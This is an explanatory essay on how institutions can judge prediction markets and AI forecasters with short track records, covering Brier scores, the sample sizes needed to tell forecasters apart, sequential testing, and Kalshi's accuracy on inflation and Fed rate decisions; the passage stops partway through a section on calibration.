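# When Institutions Should Rely on Prediction Markets and AI Forecasters That Have Little Track Record

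## What are prediction-market and AI forecasts, and who has begun to rely on them?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Users read a contract's price as a probability, so 32 cents on a one-dollar contract means a 32% chance. An AI forecaster is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, usually with search tools and a fixed procedure. Both are forecast sources, meaning anything that regularly produces forecasts an institution could use, including surveys and panels of people.

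The idea of prediction markets is much older than today's exchanges. In 2007 a group of scholars including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman published a statement supporting their use as an aid to public and private decisions. Google, the CIA and British intelligence analysts all tried small internal markets, according to a critical survey in the magazine Asterisk (2026) by someone who runs an AI forecasting company. Kalshi, the largest prediction market under US federal regulation, opened only in 2021. Trading on Kalshi and its main rival, Polymarket, passed $50 billion in 2025, up from $16 billion the year before, according to The Economist's *How Kalshi can help the Federal Reserve* (2026). Most of that money was on sports, and only 1–2% was on growth, jobs and inflation.

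AI forecasters good enough to interest an institution are even newer. So anyone who wants to use either kind of source has little track record to judge it by. A track record is the set of forecasts a source made before anyone knew the outcomes, together with those outcomes.

### From a price to a probability

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a staff working paper of the US Federal Reserve, describes how prediction markets work for economic contracts. A buyer pays between 1 and 99 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The exchange takes no side, so every buyer needs a seller. Someone who pays 40 cents stands to gain 60 or lose 40, which is a good bet only if they think the event is more than 40% likely. Anyone who thinks it is less likely would do better to sell. The price settles where the two sides balance,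 which is why it is read as a probability, called the implied probability.

Many economic contracts come as a ladder of thresholds. On 22 July 2025, for instance, traders could bet on where the Federal Reserve's interest rate would stand after its meeting in December. "Above 4.0%" had last traded at 40 cents and "above 4.25%" at 22 cents. The Fed sets its rate as a range a quarter of a point wide, and the contract refers to the top of that range. If the top ends up above 4.0% but not above 4.25%, the range must be 4.0–4.25%, and the chance of that is the difference between the two prices:

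40% − 22% = 18%

That leaves 22% for anything higher and 60% for anything lower. Diercks and colleagues repeat the subtraction along the ladder to get a probability for every possible rate. Futures on the same interest rate, an older instrument, give only an average. An average of 4.1% could mean that traders are nearly sure of the outcome or that they are split between a cut and a rise, and a central bank would want to know which.

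### Why a price is not quite a belief

People buy some contracts as insurance. Take a company with a large loan at a floating rate. It suffers if interest rates stay high, so a dollar that arrives in that event is worth more to it than a dollar that arrives otherwise. If the dollar is worth *m* times as much in the bad event, and the company believes the event has probability *p*, the highest price it should pay is

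*mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20% and *m* at 1.3, that comes to about 24.5 cents. If enough traders are in the company's position, the price will be near 24.5 cents even though everyone believes the probability is 20%. Economists call the difference a risk premium, and Diercks and colleagues acknowledge that it may distort Kalshi's prices. They also point out that Kalshi has many small private traders, who probably have less to insure than the banks and funds that dominate older markets. That could make the distortion smaller, but it is a conjecture about traders' motives.

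Thin trading causes a different problem, which is outdated prices. When nobody trades a contract on a given day, the Fed paper carries over the last price from an earlier day, and this can leave contracts on unlikely outcomes with old prices. Suppose "above 4.5%" last traded on Monday at 25 cents, and good inflation news then pushed "above 4.25%" down to 22 cents. Subtraction now gives the range between them a probability of minus 3%. Diercks and colleagues prevent this by starting from the most likely outcome and working outward, never letting a higher threshold be more probable than a lower one. This makes the probabilities consistent but doesn't bring the old prices up to date.

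Even a fresh price may reflect very little money. The Economist reported in May 2026 that trading on Kalshi was often so thin that a $500 bet could move a price. Sources also differ on which price to use. Asterisk takes the midpoint between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, while the Fed paper prefers the last trade because the gap between bid and ask on unlikely outcomes is sometimes very wide. Bettors have also long overpaid for long shots and underpaid for favourites. Researchers at Europe's Centre for Economic Policy Research found this pattern on Kalshi too, including in economic contracts, according to Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper*. An event whose contract trades at 5 cents therefore probably has a little less than a 5% chance of happening.

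### How an AI forecaster gets to a number

An AI forecaster makes predictions without any trading, usually by running a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that developers call a scaffold. The scaffold takes the model through a long research process, using prepared prompts, search tools and instructions on when to start subagents, which are additional copies of a model that each do part of the work.

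In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes trying an AI forecaster built by the company FutureSearch. He wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project to end the common cold would succeed. That question was too vague to forecast, so he asked how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system had three subagents at work and had read 16 websites. After five minutes, it returned a probability of 7%, with 212 sources and a written rationale, at a cost of $8. The rationale was that more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's own timetable left little room for trials and approval, people might not bother with a daily nasal spray, and nobody measures colds well enough to confirm a halving.

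AI forecasters appeal to institutions because they can answer nearly any question immediately. A prediction market needs a crowd willing to bet on the question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that a team of superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate results in past forecasting tournaments) costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

It is hard to tell whether 7% was a good answer. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but three forecasters who draw on the same public evidence can all make the same mistake, and nobody can score the answer before 2040. The rationale does not settle the question either. Forecasters have to be judged on their track records, because language models share with human experts "a talent for plausible self-justification", as the economist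 Tim Harford writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

### Scoring a record

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

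Two hypothetical sources forecast whether a central bank will raise its rate at each of five meetings. The flat source gives a 40% chance every time, while the varied source changes its forecast from meeting to meeting.

| Meeting | Did the bank raise? | Flat source | Squared gap | Varied source | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (1) | 40% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | No (0) | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
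| 3 | No (0) | 40% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4 | Yes (1) | 40% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 5 | No (0) | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | 0.24 | | 0.102 |

The varied source wins easily, even though it favored the wrong outcome at the third meeting. That miss accounts for most of its score, because squaring gives confident errors much more weight.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a source gives 70%, about 70% should happen. By this test the flat source is perfect. It gave 40% five times, and the bank raised its rate at two meetings out of five. It is also useless, because the committee's watchers would have seen the same number before a rise as before a hold. Statisticians make the point exact by splitting the Brier score into parts:

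Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the parts, one groups the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it measures how well the source tells likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events: it is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The flat source has no calibration error and no resolution, which leaves it with the full 0.24. So an advertisement that a market or a model is "well calibrated" covers only part of what a buyer needs to know. (As for the varied source, five forecasts cannot show whether it is calibrated at all, since it used each probability once.)

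Published scores often use other scales. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses an index on which, as Harford explains, a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always answers 50% would score 50. A forecaster who gave 68.9% to events that all happened, and 31.1% to events that all failed to happen, would score 68.9. These reference points fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), before ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty. The varied source in the table would score about 68, close to the October 2026 scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI forecasters. Even forecasters this good make many forecasts like the one for the third meeting.

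### Watching, informing, triggering

"Relying on" a forecast can mean three things. An institution *watches* a forecast when its staff look at the number regularly, and perhaps log it, but no decision depends on it. A forecast *informs* a judgement when somebody weighs it with other evidence and remains free to decide against it. It *triggers* an action or a headline when the number alone is enough to cause one. If the forecast is badly wrong, an institution that watches it has lost some staff time, and one that lets it inform a judgement still has other evidence as a check. An institution that lets it trigger an action or a headline has no such check.

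Whether a forecast informs or triggers an action depends more on the procedure than on the action itself. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers an intelligence service that assigns more analysts to a country when the market price of a political event there rises. If the head of the desk considers the price before deciding, the forecast informs the decision. If a standing rule moves the analysts whenever the price passes 30%, the forecast triggers the move, even though moving them takes little effort and is easy to reverse. The institute doubts that the signal is much use unless the price shows a clear trend.

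Most official use in 2026 involves only light reliance. In February 2026, Anthony Diercks of the Federal Reserve Board and two academic co-authors recommended Kalshi's prices to policymakers after finding them about as accurate as established forecasts, or more so. They also announced a public website for following the prices, "subject to approval". This invites policymakers to watch the prices and perhaps be informed by them. The paper carries the standard notice that its conclusions are not those of the Board.

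Newsrooms have gone further. On 11 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the odds on Polymarket of inflation at or above 2.8% had jumped past 90% on news from the war in Iran, which Asterisk cites as an example of how fast such markets react. The price helped to interpret an event that was already news. EconoTimes' *Kalshi prices 75% chance of higher Fed rate band in December* (2026), published on 8 November, is a plain case of triggering, because it reported the price itself as the news. AI forecasts have also begun to appear in print. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, shows the probabilities of three AI forecasters beside those of experts and an online crowd.

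There is less evidence that governments rely on these forecasts. In March 2026 the defence and foreign policy site War on the Rocks (2026) reported that policymakers, among others, increasingly cite Polymarket's prices in geopolitical crises, but named no decision based on them. Two months later the research organisation RAND published a proposal for American intelligence analysts, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026). It presents forecasting methods as a complement to the analysts' existing techniques, not a replacement. But RAND has closed its own crowd-forecasting programme, in which several thousand people made forecasts that informed its policy research.

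### The cost of waiting and the cost of haste

An institution that waits for a long track record before consulting a forecaster misses useful warnings in the meantime. In June 2025, when President Trump said he was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear programme, many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect. Prediction markets implied a 58% chance of strikes that week, and it later emerged that seven B-2 bombers were already on their way.

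An institution that adopts these forecasts early risks lending its authority to their errors. Kalshi opened in July 2021 with weekly contracts on COVID-19, the sort of public-health market that experts had asked for. One was on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 for the week ending 28 December. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, but cases did exceed 35,000. Asterisk, which reports these events, adds that the contracts drew only about $8,000 of trading each. No hospital system or disease agency seems to have used them, so the miss did little harm. If a health ministry had printed the 3% in its bulletin, hospitals would have read it as the ministry's own view, without knowing that it was based on a few thousand dollars of bets.

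Neither episode is much evidence about accuracy. An event with a 58% chance fails to happen 42 times in a hundred, and an event with a 3% chance sometimes happens. An institution could have watched both prices with little effort or risk. The hard choice is whether to let such a number inform or trigger a decision before there are enough outcomes to tell a good source from a lucky one.

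## How long must a track record be before it tells you anything?

In the table of five rate decisions, the varied source scored 0.102 and the flat source 0.24. With only five outcomes, luck could account for much of even this large a difference. To judge the lead, we need to know how far apart two scores could be by luck alone.

Niall MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, won his department's first football prediction tournament, on the 2010 World Cup, with back-of-the-envelope probabilities. He finished 0.002 ahead of his head of department, who had copied the bookmakers' odds. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) calculates how large a margin would have been evidence of skill, and concludes that he had probably been lucky.

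### From disagreement to sample size

Take one question whose true probability is *p*. One forecaster gives it *q* and the other gives it *r*. The outcome *X* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The gap between their squared errors is

(*r* − *X*)² − (*q* − *X*)² = (*r* − *q*)(*r* + *q* − 2*X*)

A positive gap means that *q* did better. *X* is the only random term in the gap, where it is multiplied by 2(*q* − *r*). The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance of the gap is 4*p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *q*)². This is at most (*r* − *q*)², because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than a quarter.

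Now average over *N* independent questions, and let δ be the typical disagreement between the forecasters (strictly, the root mean square of *r* − *q*). The standard deviation of the average gap, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is at most

δ / √*N*

For the five rate decisions, δ is about 0.32, so the standard deviation could be as high as 0.14. The varied source led by 0.138. Two equally good sources that disagreed this much could finish at least that far apart about one time in three.

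To find how much of the gap comes from skill, suppose that one forecaster's probability, *q*, is always the true probability. MacKay calls this imaginary forecaster the "savant". On average *X* equals *p*, which is now also *q*, so the expected gap on a question is (*r* − *q*)², and over many questions it averages δ². Squaring makes the gap small. A forecaster who is always ten percentage points off is expected to score only 0.01 worse than the savant, when scores of 0.1 or 0.2 are normal.

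The usual bar for a convincing difference is two standard deviations, which luck alone exceeds about one time in twenty. The expected gap reaches it when

δ² = 2δ / √*N*, which gives *N* = 4 / δ²

| Typical disagreement (δ) | Expected gap in Brier score (δ²) | Questions needed (4/δ²) | Years at eight questions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 100 | 12.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 400 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1,600 | 200 |
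| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 10,000 | 1,250 |

The last column applies to a body like the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, which has eight scheduled meetings a year. If it asks one question per meeting, it needs fifty years to tell a perfect source from one that is typically ten points off. With only a few years of meetings, one surprise can determine the result of the comparison, as a single meeting largely does in the Federal Reserve paper on Kalshi.

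Fewer questions are enough when the true probabilities are extreme, because the factor 4*p*(1 − *p*) is then well below 1. It is 0.36 for events with a 10% or 90% chance and 0.19 for events with a 5% or 95% chance. At 5% or 95%, the 1,600 questions in the third row become about 300. This reduction applies to many rate decisions, which are nearly certain by the day of the meeting, but two competent sources will seldom differ by as much as five points on such questions.

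Two other things increase the number of questions needed. First, if the expected gap is exactly two standard deviations, the actual gap has only an even chance of exceeding two standard deviations. An institution that wants an 80% chance of detecting the better source needs about 8/δ² questions, twice the number in the table. Second, no real source always gives the true probability. If the better source is only slightly nearer the truth than the other, the expected gap *g* can be far smaller than δ². The number of questions is then 4δ²/*g*², so halving the gap quadruples it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) get similar numbers in *Foresight Arena*, a company's proposal for testing AI forecasters against market prices. They calculate that about 350 resolved questions give an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score, and that an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times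 as many.

These numbers are less discouraging than they look, because a small δ also makes the choice between sources less important. Two sources that are always within five points of each other will rarely lead to different decisions. The choice is harder when a source agrees with the old one nearly all the time but differs on a few important occasions. Only those occasions provide evidence about which source is better, no matter how many routine questions the track record includes.

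### Four years between outcomes

American presidential elections are an extreme case, with many competing forecasts but only one outcome every four years. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculate how long it would take to find out whether the forecasters are any good.

They begin with an easy test, in which a forecaster and a pundit who flips a coin each pick the winner of every election. Their assumptions all favour a quick answer. The forecaster's skill never changes, the pundit can't see the forecast, and each election is independent of the last. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections, has only a 37.5% chance of being ahead after one election. The pundit has a 12.5% chance of being ahead, and otherwise they are level. The forecaster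 needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of the better record. At 85% accuracy it takes 12 elections, and at 55% it takes 559.

The second test uses probabilities. FiveThirtyEight's final forecast in 2020 gave Joe Biden an 89% chance of winning. Grimmer and colleagues suppose this was exactly right and that the same election recurs every four years. An "oracle" forecasts 89% each time, and a rival forecasts 85%. It would take 2,588 years for the oracle to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than the rival.

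MacKay's formula gives about 660 elections, close to the 647 that Grimmer and colleagues get by exact calculation. Here δ is 0.04, 4*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.39, and a 95% chance of being ahead requires an expected lead of 1.645 standard deviations rather than two. Against a forecaster who always says 50%, the oracle needs only seven elections, so a short record can expose a bad forecaster even though ranking two good ones can take hundreds of elections.

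Even if each presidential election is counted as 51 contests, one in each state and one in the District of Columbia, it can take more than 80 years to tell two forecasters apart. Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, simulated 4,000 years of elections from it, and checked when its record would become distinguishable from those of four rivals. Judged by Brier score on the states, it took 21 elections to distinguish the model from The Economist's forecast and 22, or 88 years, to distinguish it from prices on the prediction market PredictIt. The PredictIt comparison needed over 1,100 state results, even though the simulation made FiveThirtyEight's probabilities exactly right.

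State results can also mislead, because a few large, close states decide the election. A forecaster may do better on the average state and worse on the national winner. The Economist's forecast was still indistinguishable from the oracle after 1,000 elections when judged on errors in the national count of electoral votes.

### Why many questions can amount to few

State results add so little because they go wrong together. If polls miss the same kind of voter everywhere, a forecaster who is wrong about Wisconsin will probably be wrong about Michigan and Pennsylvania as well. Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Suppose a forecaster answers *N* questions in each of *T* periods. Let σ² be the variance of a single result (right or wrong), and let ρ be the correlation between any two results in the same period. Results in different periods are independent. The variance of the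 forecaster's measured accuracy is then

σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*) + σ²ρ/*T*

More questions per period shrink the first term. They do nothing to the second, which shrinks only as periods go by.

Suppose a finance ministry tests an AI forecaster on 100 economic questions a month for a year, and that ρ is 0.1. The first term is 0.9σ²/1,200, or 0.00075σ², and the second is 0.1σ²/12, or 0.00833σ², so the variance is 0.00908σ². If the questions were independent, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The ministry's 1,200 forecasts therefore provide as much information as 1/0.00908, or about 110, independent questions. Even with a million questions a month, a year-long trial could not provide more information than *T*/ρ = 120 independent questions.

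The same arithmetic applies to the gap in Brier scores between two sources, with ρ as the correlation between gaps on different questions. The ministry would have to continue for more than three and a half years to reach the equivalent of the 400 independent questions in the second row of the table, rather than the four months it would take if its questions were independent.

Nobody knows ρ in advance, and the answer depends heavily on it. The year's trial is worth about 400 independent questions if ρ is 0.02, but only about 39 if it is 0.3. ρ will be high when a single shock settles many questions. For example, a jump in the oil price can decide a month of contracts on inflation, interest rates and growth. ρ will be higher still among contracts that set different interest-rate thresholds for the same meeting, such as "above 4.0%" and "above 4.25%". Vendors are most likely to advertise the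 total number of resolved questions, but that total tells you little unless you also know how many separate months or events the questions cover.

Real track records are usually even less informative than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that a forecaster is equally likely to be right on every question, but many questions are easy. As Grimmer and colleagues point out, some states are so safe that anybody can call them, so a correct call there is hardly evidence of skill.

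### Scoring the margin as well as the winner

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who helps produce The Economist's election forecast, has a good reply to part of this. In a 2024 blog post, *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, he accepts the paper's mathematics but objects to reducing each election to a winner and a loser, because forecasters also predict the vote share. He notes that in 1984 a good model could predict that Ronald Reagan would win and that he would get about 60% of the two-party vote. It does not take a century of results to show that treating that election as a coin flip would have been ridiculous.

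Suppose a forecast gives a candidate 52% of the vote with a standard deviation of two points. If more than half the vote wins, this implies an 84% chance of winning. The candidate gets 44%. Knowing only that the candidate lost would tell us very little about the forecast, because a candidate with an 84% chance should lose about one time in six. But the vote share was four standard deviations below the prediction, so this single election is enough to show that something is badly wrong with the forecast.

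The same method works for many economic forecasts. An institution can compare all the probabilities from a Kalshi ladder on inflation with the published figure, instead of asking only whether inflation came in above 3%. The method does not help with events that have no margin, such as one country attacking another. Governments have the fewest alternatives to a market or an AI forecaster on those questions.

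Gelman's post also includes a suggestion from Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, for a fairer benchmark than a coin-flipper, one that starts from how each state voted last time. A coin-flipper is too easy to beat because everyone knows that Wyoming will vote Republican and Connecticut Democratic. For an institution, the equivalent benchmark is whatever it could use for free, such as last month's figure or the forecast it already has. A forecaster's lead over a better benchmark is smaller, so it takes a longer record to detect.

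The other part of the reply is that some forecasts are bad in ways that anyone who understands the method can see without waiting for results. Gelman's example is the models that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016. A modeller can arrive at such a figure by forgetting that polls have errors beyond those of random sampling. Grimmer and colleagues agree that such reasoning can rule out implausible forecasts, but they doubt that theory can settle a dispute between serious rivals, because analysts disagree about which modelling choices are sound and which are ad hoc.

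The two sides nearly agree on that last point. Gelman writes that once the field is down to reasonable forecasts, "it's pretty much impossible to choose between them on empirical grounds." The record of recent elections supports him. Forecasts based on polls came closer to the vote share in 2008 and 2012, and forecasts based on the economy and incumbency, made weeks or months earlier, came closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, their average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points. Anyone who chose the poll-based forecasts because of their record in the first two elections would have had the less accurate forecasts in the next two.

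So an institution can reject a poor source fairly quickly by looking at margins and at the method, but it usually can't choose between two good sources on their records alone.

### Rare disasters

A track record helps least with events that almost never happen, which are the events institutions most want to be warned about. Extreme probabilities reduce the role of luck in comparing two sources, as shown above, but they also limit how far apart the two forecasts can be. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a source that understates it can be off by at most 0.001.

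Earthquake forecasters have studied this because they divide the map into thousands of small cells and give a probability for each. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, consider 10,000 cells, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake. They chose that figure to resemble the estimated risk around the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before its 2009 earthquake. One forecast gives the true probability, which implies about ten earthquakes across the map, and the other gives a third of it, which implies about three. At the usual 95% confidence, the Brier score favours the true forecast only if there are more than 12 earthquakes, and the lower forecast only if there are fewer than two. In 79% of cases the number falls in between and the score favours neither.

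A threefold error in the probability of a disaster is serious, but 10,000 cells are usually too few to reveal it. By the formula above, revealing it would take about 36,000 cells, which a ministry asking one such question a month would need about 3,000 years to collect.

The Brier score is also poorly suited to rare disasters because it counts absolute differences between probabilities. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a source that gives zero will on average score better than one that gives 3 in 1,000. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems better. It is the logarithm of the probability that a source gave to what happened, so a source that gave zero to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty. With the same data, the logarithmic score is also conclusive slightly more often than the Brier score, though it is still inconclusive in 70%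 of cases.

They advise doing this calculation before a trial starts, using the two forecasts and the expected number of outcomes to check whether the trial could distinguish the forecasts at all. If it could not, the institution has to look for evidence elsewhere. It might test the source on milder, more common events of the same kind, but that assumes that skill at forecasting small floods, for example, carries over to large ones. Grimmer and colleagues consider the same approach for elections, judging a presidential forecaster by its record on sports or congressional races, and think it unlikely to be useful.

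### Checking a record while it grows

The calculations so far assume that someone fixes the number of questions in advance and checks the result once. In practice, staff see the scores every month and are tempted to stop as soon as the new source is significantly ahead. Each extra check makes it more likely that they will choose the new source because of a lucky streak. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts from two equally good sources. An ordinary test at the 5% level should wrongly favor the new source in 5% of trials. When they also checked after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped at the first significant result, the test wrongly favored the new source in 12% of trials.

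Their remedy is to treat the test as a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and backs the new source against the old one, on terms that cannot be favourable if the old source is at least as good. Under the Brier score, the forecast nearer the true probability scores better on average, so the break-even point is halfway between the two forecasts. If the old source gives an event 40% and the new one gives it 60%, the break-even point is 50%. The bettor's money is multiplied by 60/50, or 1.2, if the event happens and by 40/50, or 0.8, if it does not. If the true probability is 50% or lower, the bettor cannot expect to gain.

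The bettor puts the whole total into each new bet through the record. Statisticians call this running total an e-value. If none of the bets is favourable, the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most one in twenty, a result known as Ville's inequality. Because that limit holds however long the betting goes on, an institution can check the total after every outcome, stop whenever it likes, and declare the new source better if the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

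This freedom makes the test somewhat slower. If the sources always gave 40% and 60%, and 60% were right, the money would grow by about 2% per question and typically take about 150 questions to reach $20, compared with 100 questions in the table above for the same disagreement. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge this, but in their case study of rainfall forecasts for four European airports, e-values and ordinary tests led to largely the same conclusions.

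A high e-value in this test is evidence only against the hypothesis that the old source is at least as good on *every* occasion, so a new source could pass by being slightly better on Sundays and much worse on other days. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) developed a version that measures which source has been better on average, which is normally what an institution wants to know. They tried it on ten years of major-league baseball, comparing FiveThirtyEight's probabilities with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. The odds were better, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. After all 25,165 games, their advantage in Brier score was somewhere between 0.0006 and 0.0027.

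The same kind of bet can test whether a single source is calibrated, which is useful to central banks. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied it to statistical models of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, using past data as it would have arrived month by month. Calibration failed in distinct episodes. One family of models was overconfident, and its worst failures came during the financial crisis in the United States and during the surge of inflation after the pandemic in the euro area. The bet's running total shows when calibration began to fail, while a conventional test of the whole period often misses such episodes because years of forecasts that were too low can cancel out years that were too high.

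Long horizons weaken these tests considerably. Year-ahead inflation forecasts made in January and February cover eleven of the same months, so their errors are not independent evidence. Grob and colleagues therefore split the monthly record into twelve sequences, each with one forecast a year, and average the results. To keep the guarantee against false alarms, they also have to raise the threshold, from 100 to about 675 for a 1% risk.

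Even a valid test describes only the past. Choe and Ramdas compared rainfall forecasts for Brussels airport and found one method ahead of a rival in 2012, no longer demonstrably ahead from late 2012 to late 2015, and ahead again from 2016. They stress that their tests show which forecaster *has been* better, and that any conclusion about the future requires an assumption the user must supply. Such an assumption may be reasonable for a weather method that stays the same from year to year. It is harder to defend for a market whose traders change as it grows, or for an AI forecaster whose record restarts with each new version of the model.

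## How accurate have prediction markets been on economic and political questions?

The fullest test on economic questions is the Federal Reserve working paper described earlier. Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's forecasts since 2022 with three established sources: the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of economists taken shortly before each official data release; federal funds futures, which are contracts on the Fed's interest rate; and the New York Fed's Survey of Market Expectations, which asks financial professionals about coming rate decisions.

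The Fed paper takes three forecasts from each set of Kalshi prices: the mean, the median (the middle value) and the mode (the most likely value). The table shows how far each one missed on average, in percentage points, on the day of the announcement. The established forecast is the Bloomberg consensus in the first three rows and futures in the last.

| | Established forecast | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
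|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Kalshi was about as accurate as the economists on core inflation and unemployment, and somewhat better on headline inflation, where its median forecast was closer by an average of 0.018 percentage points. Inflation figures are published in tenths of a point, so this gap is equivalent to being a tenth closer about one month in six and equally close in the other months. Kalshi's contracts on annual headline inflation began only in November 2022, so there are only about three years of monthly releases to compare.

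The median's lead is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that two equally good sources would differ this much up to one time in ten. Kalshi's mean has a root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses, of 0.080 against Bloomberg's 0.100, a difference significant at the 5% level. But the paper makes 18 such comparisons with Bloomberg (three Kalshi forecasts, two measures of error and three economic series), and only three are significant at the 10% level or better. Luck alone would produce about two, though this is only a rough benchmark because the comparisons overlap. But Kalshi was not significantly worse than Bloomberg in any of them.

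### The perfect record on interest rates

The paper's most striking result is that the median and mode of Kalshi's forecasts on the day before each Fed meeting since 2022 matched the Fed's decision every time. The Fed held 32 scheduled meetings from January 2022 to December 2025, so the record covers at most 32 decisions. A forecaster that is wrong 9% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 32 in a row right.

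Most of those decisions were also easy to predict by the day before. Diercks and colleagues trace the difference between Kalshi and futures to one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. Kalshi's prices favored the half-point cut, which the Fed made. Kalshi would not have a perfect record if the Fed had made the smaller cut.

The comparison also favours Kalshi because it uses Kalshi's mode, which is always a rate the Fed could choose and so can be exactly right. Futures give an average of the possible rates, which is slightly off whenever traders have any doubt. Kalshi's mean, the fairer comparison, missed by the same amount on average as futures and had a larger root mean square error, 0.03 against 0.02. These results give no evidence that Kalshi's traders knew more than futures traders.

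Kalshi was slightly more accurate than futures about 60 days before a Fed meeting, and about as accurate as the New York Fed's survey at 150 days. But the survey comes out once every six weeks, while Kalshi's prices can change at any time. For example, the implied probability of a rate cut in July 2025 rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell after a strong jobs report. Kalshi also gives probabilities for the full range of outcomes for growth, unemployment and core inflation, which no established financial market offers. These features give a central bank a better reason to watch Kalshi than the small differences in accuracy do.

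These results depend on the choice of the last trade as the price. When Diercks and colleagues tried the midpoint between bids and offers instead, the errors on interest rates jumped around much more. (The paper is also preliminary.)

*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) tests Kalshi's forecasts of monthly inflation against simple rules. For headline inflation, Kalshi's root mean square error was 0.169 points, compared with 0.331 for repeating the previous month's figure and 0.274 for a six-month average. For core inflation, Kalshi was about as good as the averages. These benchmarks are much easier to beat than the Bloomberg consensus. The error of 0.169 is also about twice what the Fed paper found for annual inflation, although the two should be similar because a surprise in the monthly figure changes the annual one by about the same amount. Differences in period or method may explain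 the gap, but it is a reason not to treat either number as a fixed measure of Kalshi's accuracy.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests betting on Polymarket over two months of data releases. A trader who bet on the Bloomberg consensus would have made money on inflation and lost the entire stake on unemployment. These mixed results mainly show that two months is too short a period to support firm conclusions.

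Kalshi had another small success with the Fed's July 2026 meeting. According to Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, futures implied a two-thirds chance that the Fed would leave rates unchanged, and Kalshi's probability was up to ten points higher. The Fed left rates unchanged. But by the arithmetic in the previous section, it could take 400 such questions to distinguish two sources whose probabilities differ by ten points.

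Weather markets provide larger samples. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) uses Kalshi contracts that repeat every day in several cities. Kalshi's error was 11% lower even when compared with the last public forecast on the morning of the day being forecast. The public forecast also moved toward Kalshi's about four times as much as Kalshi's moved toward it. So a market can add information to a good official forecast, but nobody yet has data on enough inflation releases or rate decisions to show the same for economics.

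### Are the probabilities calibrated?

A central bank that uses Kalshi's full range of probabilities needs them to be accurate, as well as the central forecast. Diercks and colleagues tested this by finding where each result fell in the distribution that Kalshi prices had implied. For example, if prices gave a 30% chance that unemployment would be 4.1% or lower, and it came in at 4.1%, that release gets a value of 0.3. If the market is calibrated, the values from many releases should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

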